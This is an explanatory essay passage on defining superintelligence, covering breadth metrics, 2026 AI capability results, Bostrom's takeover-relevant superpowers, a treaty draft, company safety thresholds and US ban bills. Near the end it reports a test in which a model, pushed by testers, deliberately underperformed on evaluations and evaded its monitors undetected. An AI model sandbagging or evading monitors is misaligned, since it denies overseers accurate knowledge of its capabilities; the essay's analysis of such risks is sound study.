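A company that wanted to announce a superintelligence could therefore raise its system's share of wins by dividing up the subjects the system is good at, and a critic could lower that share by dividing up housework. If the critic splits the handling of objects into nine families, the system wins only nine of 18 and fails even the majority rule.

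Splitting a broad family can also reveal a loss within it. The system leads in writing by 92 to 90, but those averages might come from scores of 97 against 88 for both reports and letters, and 82 against 94 for novels. If writing is split into these three families, the system wins ten families of 12, which is too few for the nine-in-ten rule.

A definition that requires winning at every task gets harder to meet as the list of tasks grows. A system that has a 99% chance of winning each task, independently of the others, has a 37% chance of winning all of 100 tasks and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of winning all of 1,000. Good's 1965 definition has this problem. A definition that requires winning at "virtually all" tasks avoids it by allowing a few losses.

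The best protection against splitting is to give each family a weight that comes from outside the list, such as its share of the hours people work. If $w_i$ is the weight of family *i*, the weights add up to 1, and $x_i$ is 1 when the system wins and 0 when it loses, then the system's breadth is

$$B = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

If handling objects takes up 10% of working hours, splitting it into three tasks leaves their combined share at 10%, so *B* stays at 90%. A more detailed list can then change the result only by revealing real losses, such as the novels.

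Someone still has to choose how to weight the tasks, though. Weighting them by working hours would give a lot of weight to driving and cleaning and almost none to pure mathematics. The AI Futures Project sets its threshold at 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, which leaves out most physical work. Either list could suit a forecast about wages, but someone worried about cyberattacks would want a different one.

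### The uneven profile of the systems of 2026

AI systems in late 2026 are far ahead of people at some intellectual work and unreliable at other work that people find routine. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation. The hypothesis held that every method for solving a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer as the puzzle grows, and computer scientists had based many other results on it.

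Genewein and colleagues list the work on this hypothesis among recent AI results, along with AI's proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. They also mention an AI run that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user take control of a computer.

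OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) looks at how much of the company's own research its coding agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

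OpenAI did not give the same tasks to a group of researchers and count their failures, so these results don't compare the AI with people. Still, a skilled researcher presumably finishes most tasks whose length researchers can estimate, so 46% is far from superhuman.

The overall rate also depends on what researchers delegate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents with these success rates would complete 52% of them. With four monitoring tasks for every serving task, they would complete 68% without being any more capable. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

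The weakest results come from robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid and scored each on ten household and industrial tasks, with ten attempts per task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which account for 30 of the 61. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

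Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and averages the ten task scores, so Astra's overall score is 71 out of 100. That score doesn't show that the robot can't do laundry.

This gap is closing. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) followed five robot benchmarks and counted the tasks that the best control program finishes in at least four out of five attempts. Their share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in these tests was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. The new model tied a knot. It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

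It is unclear whether housework should count, since most definitions refer to intellectual or cognitive tasks, and Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about robots out of their report. One of Artificial Analysis's tasks is to find a checkmate in one move and play it on a physical board. Finding the move is plainly cognitive, but setting the piece down on the right square takes vision, planning and correction of mistakes, and none of the definitions makes clear whether that counts as cognitive. Performance also depends on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

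Even if we ignore robots, the systems of 2026 do not meet most definitions of superintelligence:

| Definition | Do the systems of late 2026 meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of September 2026 | Yes | It sets no threshold |
| Bostrom, 2014, if "humans" are typical adults | Arguably, if only desk work counts | They far exceed a typical adult in most academic fields |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2009 | No | The best people still lead in many fields |
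| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No | Good staff still do better at much office work |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | No | The same |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | No | They do not reliably beat individual experts, let alone large groups |
| Good, 1965 | No | One lost activity is enough to fail |

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for human employees on Epoch AI's office tasks. The year's best results also come from several different systems, but a definition of superintelligence applies to one system at a time.

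### Whether intelligence has too many dimensions

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, develop a related argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

They argue that human intelligence is specialized. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognizing objects, and these abilities seem simple only because we have them. People are poor at many other things. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Bats and other animals navigate by echolocation, which hardly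 any human can do well.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the kind Legg and Hutter defined. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer, probably correctly, that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. But a definition of superintelligence that refers to "domains of interest" needs only a set of tasks that people care about, whether or not people are general.

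They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem, and argue that a specialist will usually beat a system that spreads its resources over many tasks. The theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn, so it doesn't rule out one system doing better than people at all the tasks people care about. The specialist argument is also weak, because the definitions compare a general system with humans, and such a system might lose at chess to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player.

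The many-dimensions objection does apply when two profiles cross. If one mind is better at languages and another at geometry, either can come out ahead, depending on how much we value each subject. It fails when one profile is higher on every dimension. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of a system and of the best people on dimension *i*, then

$$a_i > b_i \text{ for every } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad \sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i b_i$$

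for any weights $w_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. We can call an experienced surgeon better than a first-year medical student at medicine without settling whether dexterity matters more than diagnosis, because the surgeon is ahead in both. The comparison doesn't even need a common scale, since it only asks who is higher on each dimension.

"Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, so the weights matter again, though often not very much. In the invented table, the system leads people by an average of 5.8 points in nine families and trails by 65 in the tenth, handling objects. If the nine share the remaining weight equally, people have the higher overall average only when handling objects gets more than about 8% of the total weight. It had 10%, so the system had the lower average. If the deficit were 10 points instead of 65, the threshold would be 37%, and few people would give handling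 objects that much weight in a measure of intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues still compare AI with people. They want to replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. This is close to a definition of superintelligence based on learning instead of current skill. They prefer learning partly because it can be measured by how fast a system adapts to a new task, while a definition based on performance needs ever more benchmarks. But "anything important" is just as open-ended. Someone would have to decide which new tasks to test, and how many the system could fail to learn and still qualify.

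### Whether a system can fill its own gaps

In his 2014 book, Bostrom answers the problem of gaps differently. A system that is good enough at improving AI can acquire the skills it lacks, or build another system that has them. He calls this indirect reach, and calls what a system can do now its direct reach. On this view, a weakness in AI research matters far more than an inability to load a washing machine.

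Indirect reach can't define superintelligence by itself, because people may have it too. Bostrom accepts that if humanity can eventually build a superintelligence, our indirect reach is the same as a superintelligence's. But he thinks a superintelligence could build other kinds of superintelligence sooner than we could build the first. A test of indirect reach therefore needs a time limit.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems can't yet fill their gaps alone. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. For each question, the team gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. The researchers behind the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

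The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are publicly sceptical of rapid self-improvement, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed. A reader pointed out that the experiment tested both the model and the software around it. Better software might have kept the agents from stopping early. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents failed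 at nearly two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Artificial Analysis's robot test also measures a modest kind of self-improvement. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep any notes and code it wrote. No model learned to do the laundry this way. This is weak evidence against Bostrom's reply, because the models had only five attempts and couldn't retrain themselves.

XDOF's results show that robot skills have nevertheless improved quickly from one model to the next. Here the developer's researchers and AI agents filled the gap together. OpenAI as a company, including its agents, clearly has some indirect reach, but nobody has shown that an agent has it without the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise treats AI that can fully build its own successors as a future possibility.

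If agents do learn to handle open-ended research, the remaining human or physical steps could still slow them down. Kirgis and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Under Amdahl's law, if AI does half the work of research a hundred times as fast, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 80% of the work at that speed, research goes 4.8 times as fast, and at 99% it goes about 50 times as fast. Nobody knows which of these cases AI research resembles. The law limits how fast a system could learn the tasks it can't yet do, such as laundry, but doesn't prevent it from eventually learning them.

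Bostrom's argument is a good reason to worry about a system that excels at AI research and little else, because it may overcome its other weaknesses. But the usual definitions concern what a system can already do, so it shouldn't be called superintelligent until it has overcome them. A definition could explicitly include indirect reach by requiring the system to win virtually all the tasks on a list after preparing without human help for, say, three months on a fixed budget. Testers could check that condition, unlike a general claim that the system could eventually learn anything.

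### When it is fair to move the bar

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the complaint that people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chess seemed to require thought until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered much less as a sign of intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test had been the best-known measure of machine intelligence since 1950, but few people paid attention when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical as soon as machines have it, to keep "real intelligence" for themselves.

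Some of these changes were justified. Chess was a proxy for general ability. People who play it brilliantly can usually do other difficult things, so it was reasonable to expect the same of a machine. Deep Blue could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor sign of general ability in machines, and dropping it as a test was ordinary scientific practice. Good had also asked for superiority in all intellectual activities 32 years before the match, so nobody invented the requirement of breadth to deny Deep Blue the title.

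A change is harder to excuse when the test was the ability itself. Suppose a mathematician said in 2020 that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be better at mathematics than any human, and now says that proving theorems isn't real mathematics. To justify the change, the mathematician needs a reason that would have been just as good in 2020. One possible reason is that mathematics also includes choosing which questions to ask. A critic could then test whether AI systems choose good ones.

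Google DeepMind's definition compares AI with large groups of experts instead of individuals. That change passes this test, although it came just as AI had begun to beat individual experts at some of their work. Good could have made the argument for using groups in 1965, when companies were already better than any single engineer at designing computers. But a forecaster who predicted in 2023 that AI would exceed every individual by 2030 should still be judged by the individual standard, even if later writers reserve the word "superintelligence" for something stronger.

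Scientific American adds that human abilities are uneven too, and that machines look uneven because we have made ourselves the standard. A list of tasks based on human jobs is still the right one for deciding whether a machine exceeds people at the things people care about, and a system that can't do a fifth of those tasks still has to learn them. The list would be unfair for ranking all possible minds, because it leaves out most of what people can't do at all, such as searching a million documents in a minute.

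Money strengthens the temptation to raise or lower the threshold. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Their agreement, as revised in October 2025, requires a panel of experts to verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI. The panel makes it harder for either company to change the standard in its own favor, but it will still have to decide whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most pay.

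## Thresholds set by what a system could bring about

A definition can name a few tasks with large consequences, such as designing better AI or breaking into well-protected computers, instead of counting the fields in which a system excels. Whether a robot can do laundry then doesn't affect the result, and neither does splitting mathematics into four subjects.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six tasks that would help a machine take control of the world, and uses them instead of an IQ score. A system has a "superpower" if it "sufficiently excels" at one of them.

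| Superpower | Skills | What the system could bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Its own rise in intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Support from individuals, organizations and states |
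| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Control of computing power, money or infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | A powerful military force or surveillance system |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Wealth, which buys influence and equipment |

Bostrom preferred this list to any score, including chess-style ratings and results from tests designed for machines. Each task is on the list because of what it could lead to, so readers have less to guess about what a system could do in practice.

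He didn't define superintelligence by this list, though he expected a full superintelligence to have all six superpowers and a lesser system to have perhaps only some. The word "sufficiently" also doesn't specify how well a system must perform. It most naturally means "well enough to produce the result in the last column", and on that reading, comparing a system with people doesn't determine whether it qualifies. A system slightly better than the best human hacker might still be unable to seize a country's infrastructure, while a million copies of a system slightly worse than that hacker might be able to.

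Bostrom was unsure whether a system could have one superpower and lack the others for long. He imagined a huge collection of humanlike minds that was enormously productive but poor at strategy, and a specialized engineering AI that could only design molecular machines. The engineering AI is more plausible if mastering a single technology would give its owner an overwhelming advantage. But it might also have to understand what its users wanted, foresee how a design would behave outside simulation, fix unexpected faults and obtain materials, which could take broad intelligence.

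A system with one superpower might use it to acquire the others. A system that excels at strategy, for example, could arrange for human programmers to improve it. A threshold meant to give warning should therefore require only one superpower. Requiring all six is closer to the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", but the warning might then come too late.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

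In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined Good's argument that intelligent machines would design ever more intelligent ones, and tried to make it without using the concept of intelligence at all. He first stated the argument in the usual terms, defining superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This version assumes that people, mice and machines all have some amount of a single property, and many researchers deny that they do.

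His alternative needs only two capacities. *G* is a capacity that can amplify itself, such as programming ability. *H* is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to solve scientific problems. The argument then runs:

1. People can create a system with more *G* than they have.
2. If one system has more *G* than another, the best system it can create is better by at least the same proportion.
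3. For any level of *H*, a high enough level of *G* guarantees it.
4. Therefore, unless something interrupts the process, *G* will rise far above the human level, and *H* will rise with it.

If the first machine has *δ* times as much *G* as people do, the machine in generation *n* can have at least

$$G_n \geq \delta^n G_0$$

where $G_0$ is the human level. Suppose people can build a system that is 10% better at programming than they are. That system can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. By the 49th generation, the newest system is more than 100 times as good as people.

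Chalmers calls the claim in the second step the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. The thesis fails if returns diminish. Suppose the first system is 10% better than people, the next is 5% better than the first, the one after that 2.5% better, and the gains keep halving. Each generation still improves on the last, but none gets more than about 21% above the human level.

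Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and other defenders of an intelligence explosion rely on implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers's best evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped to design the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But comparing what two people produced doesn't show that a chain of designers, each building the next, would keep gaining at the same rate. Chalmers's better reply is that the thesis doesn't have to hold for all systems or forever. In the 10% example, 49 generations of one kind of system are enough.

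The second step also depends on the scale. If programming ability doubles in every generation, it might go from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100% to 50% and then 33%, and the step fails. Chalmers saw this problem in the original argument and restricted the argument to scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence. His alternative needs no definition of intelligence, but *G* must still be something a system can have twice as much of, so Michell's question applies here too. A measure of output might meet this requirement, such as how many working programs of a given kind a system can write in a day.

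Chalmers treats the third step as an open question. He finds it easier to believe that science would improve along with programming than that happiness would. The link can be indirect, since a designer that wasn't happy might still be able to create happy systems. He thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, because people or machines may decide not to build the next generation.

Chalmers's approach suggests setting a threshold by choosing the capacity that matters, stating a level of it, and treating any self-amplifying capacity as an early sign. It doesn't specify the level, however. Chalmers is interested in systems that "far exceed" humans in *G* and *H*, but he leaves "far" as undefined as Good did in his definition.

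### A treaty that defines superintelligence by destruction

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building ASI. Their introduction describes ASI in the usual way, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the treaty text covers any AI with cognitive performance so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

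The wording requires the danger to come from the system's intellect. A simple program wired to a nuclear arsenal could kill billions of people, but it wouldn't count, because its power would come from the weapons.

No inspector could safely check whether a system meets this definition, so the draft adds a presumption. If a developer breaks the treaty's limits on training without explicit permission from the coalition's technical body, the other countries must assume that the developer is trying to create ASI. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations the training uses:

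| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the training beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

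The drafters need the presumption because the treaty lets countries act against projects "aimed at" ASI, with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Without the presumption, countries would have to prove what a developer intended, and the developer could claim to be building something else, such as a better translation program. Scher and colleagues also think a well-intentioned developer could create ASI by accident, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. A numerical limit leaves less room for rival interpretations, and they compare theirs with the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

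The presumption will sometimes be false. A laboratory that trained a huge model without permission would count as seeking superintelligence even if the model could only forecast the weather. The laboratory could have asked for an exemption, which the draft allows for safe uses such as medical technology. The drafters worry more that better methods could produce a dangerous system below the limit. They would therefore restrict research on such methods, test permitted models, and tighten the limits if necessary.

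By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations, and none could destroy humanity. Whether someone has broken the treaty depends on the count of operations, not on the definition that justifies the treaty.

### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies already act on thresholds based on the effects a model could have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, most of which describe levels of ability that would pose severe risks and require strong new safeguards. A company chooses a harm to prevent, describes an ability that would make it feasible, and tests its models for that ability. Once a model has the ability, the company must tighten security or restrict access. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, sets its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic scenario.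 None of these thresholds defines superintelligence, but they are the nearest working example of a definition based on effects.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same 12 companies' documents in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 100% would mean a document fully met a criterion.

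| What Stelling and colleagues scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds described in words | Best score 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| Risk thresholds with numbers | 8 of 12 companies at 10% or below |
| Tracking of risk factors outside the model | 10 of 12 at 10% or below |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| All 65 criteria together | Median 18%, best 34% (Anthropic) |

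Many companies promised to act if a model gave an attacker "meaningful uplift", without saying how much help that was. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its document requires. But a threshold that outsiders can't interpret fails the test that two competent judges should reach the same verdict.

OpenAI has a more precise threshold for AI that speeds up its own development, which is close to Chalmers's *G*. The threshold is met when a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's model o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. If such a step took 25 weeks in 2024, it would now have to take five. Checking this doesn't require knowing how intelligent the AI is. Even so, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to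 make its thresholds measurable and open to outside enforcement.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached one of its highest thresholds, making it the first model the company had rated "Critical" in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and experts' tests with well-protected software. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave fewer people access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

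This threshold doesn't depend on a comparison with people, and knowing that Astra has reached it tells you something definite about what the model can do. It resembles Bostrom's hacking superpower but is easier to reach, since breaking into a system is easier than keeping control of it while people try to take it back. The words "many" and "well-protected" still leave room for judgment.

Companies also rate each ability separately, as Bostrom's list would suggest. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that in October 2026 Google DeepMind listed both of its AI research thresholds as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon, one of the strongest models at the time. Astra passed the hacking threshold even though it did poorly on Epoch AI's office tasks.

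### Proxies for an act nobody can try

OpenAI could test Astra's hacking directly, because breaking into a browser in a laboratory harms nobody. Testers can't safely run a trial of destroying humanity or taking control of the world, so they have to rely on proxies, usually the separate steps that such a plan would require.

Proxies are better at ruling out a plan than at showing that it would work. If a plan needs ten steps and the system can't do one of them, the plan fails. If the system has an independent 90% chance of completing each step, it would pass most tests of individual steps but have only a 35% chance of completing all ten. Ruling out one plan also doesn't rule out others. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to find better plans than any people could think of, so a list of steps drawn up by people is least reliable for the systems the definition is about.

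The best reply is to set the threshold below the decisive act. Testers can check whether a system finds unknown flaws in real software, or whether it halves the time needed to develop the next model. A regulator can use such thresholds to stop a project while that is still possible. However, a system that reaches one may be well short of superintelligence, so these thresholds work better as warnings than as definitions.

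### How far success depends on the world's defenses

Suppose a system can break into 60% of the world's hospitals in January, but by June the hospitals have fixed enough flaws to cut the figure to 20%. If the threshold is half of all hospitals, the system meets it in January but not in June, although nobody has changed the system. Bostrom likewise notes that an agent's power to shape the future depends on how its abilities compare with its opponents'.

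The treaty's definition could, oddly, exclude machines that outperform every human at everything. If a thousand such machines, all equally capable, protected humanity from one another, perhaps none of them could destroy humanity, and none would then count as a superintelligence.

Safety rules should depend on how well the world can defend against harm. Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. On that view, a company should tighten its rules when attackers get cheaper tools and can relax them when defenders catch up. To do this, it must track conditions outside the model, which 10 of the 12 companies barely promised to do.

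A forecaster needs a threshold that doesn't change over time, and can set one by specifying the year of the defenses, much as Genewein and colleagues gave their imaginary experts the technology of 2010. "Able to defeat the defenses of 2025" would mean the same thing in 2035, though testers would have to reconstruct those defenses.

Bostrom's book also contains a threshold that assumes no intelligent opponent, so passing it doesn't depend on anyone's defenses. A set of abilities passes if a patient system that was careful about risks to its own survival could use them to colonize much of the reachable universe. But a united and patient humanity might pass too, so the threshold can't distinguish a superintelligence from us.

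### What a failed test shows

A model can fail a test because testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better, so they want the treaty's technical body to track such methods.

A model could also fail an evaluation on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. Astra did this under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Still, if a model can hide an ability when asked, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

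When success is rare, a test can also miss a capability by chance. A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. That success rate would be a poor exam score, but it could be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

Developers can respond by leaving a safety margin. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that had not reached its developer's threshold for helping cyberattackers but had crossed a lower, early-warning threshold. Developers can also shift the burden of proof. Before it rated Astra as Critical, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that level.

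Both replies work for safety rules, where unnecessary caution wastes time and money but a missed danger could do far more harm. They work less well for a definition, because "nobody has ruled out that this system is superintelligent" could be true of a very capable system or of a mediocre one that nobody has tested properly.

### Danger as part of the definition

If a superintelligence is by definition able to destroy humanity, nobody can coherently argue that one would be too weak to do so. The choice of definition alone would seem to settle a disagreement about power. Someone who believes that computers will surpass every scientist but still be unable to defeat eight billion people would have to say that superintelligence will never arrive.

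The definition allows for a friendly superintelligence because it depends on what the system *could* do, not what it would do. The treaty leaves open whether a machine with such power could be made safe, and is meant to last only until developers can create ASI safely.

It is also reasonable for a treaty to include danger in its definition of superintelligence. Lawmakers usually define what they ban by the feature that makes it worth banning, and countries would have little reason to accept inspections of their data centers over a machine that could never threaten anyone. Scher and colleagues kept the ordinary meaning in their introduction and labeled the treaty's definition "operational".

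Researchers who want to ask how dangerous a superintelligence would be need a definition that doesn't assume the answer, and thresholds based on effects can provide one. For example, Bostrom's list includes economic productivity, and Chalmers's *H* could be the ability to bring about world peace. A threshold such as "could develop a safe vaccine against any new virus within a month" describes a consequence that matters to everyone, and leaves open whether the same system could also cause a pandemic.

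## Definitions put to use in legislation and forecasting

In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and each bill had to define what it would ban. Bostrom could leave "greatly exceeds" open because his definition carried no criminal penalties, but a prosecutor has to show that a particular system meets the definition. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts superintelligence by 2035 needs a way to tell in 2035 whether the prediction came true.

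### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's American bill, defines artificial superintelligence as any system that meets either of two tests. The performance test covers any system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The disempowerment test covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

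The performance test is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definitions or the wording of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. A system only has to "match" people, not surpass them. One that equals people in 200 fields out of 500 arguably covers a broad range, though it falls well short of "virtually all". The test also doesn't specify which people count. It is therefore closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra would probably meet the performance test too.

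The sponsors have also described the ban as applying at a higher threshold. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human". When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reported a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability. A system as good as an ordinary professional in most fields would match people without being smarter than all of them. Whether the ban covers systems that match people or only those that surpass them could therefore decide whether the developers of such a system face up to 20 years in prison under the bill.

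The performance test also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed abilities. This stops a company from avoiding the ban by switching off one feature before an inspection. But developers keep finding ways to make old models more capable, so a model could become illegal years after its release because somebody else published a better method.

The disempowerment test resembles the one in the 2025 draft agreement, except for the word "undermining". A system that flooded an election with convincing forgeries might undermine the US government without disempowering humanity. A court could decide that undermining counts only when it is a means of disempowering humanity, but the summary supports either reading.

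### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", even for use inside a company. The term means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. They include the ability to:

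- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason gives the first two, and the other three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. Whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the word "automate"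 has no such qualifier.

The argument about research depends on how much of it a system must automate. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October, so they automate some research but not all of it. The argument about hacking is stronger, because OpenAI itself has rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. The trait of deceiving humans may be broader still, since read literally it covers a poker program that bluffs. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who ignored signs of a listed trait could be guilty without wanting to build anything dangerous.

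Casar told reporters, before Reason's article appeared, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That offers some reassurance to a company whose program only reads X-rays, but not to the developer of a general-purpose model. A better defense of the bill is that its sponsors cited the abilities of current models as a reason for it, so they may well want it to cover those models. One supporter, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Anyone who believes this has good reason to act before a system is plainly superintelligent. But the ban would then depend mainly on its list of traits and hardly at all on its definition of superintelligence.

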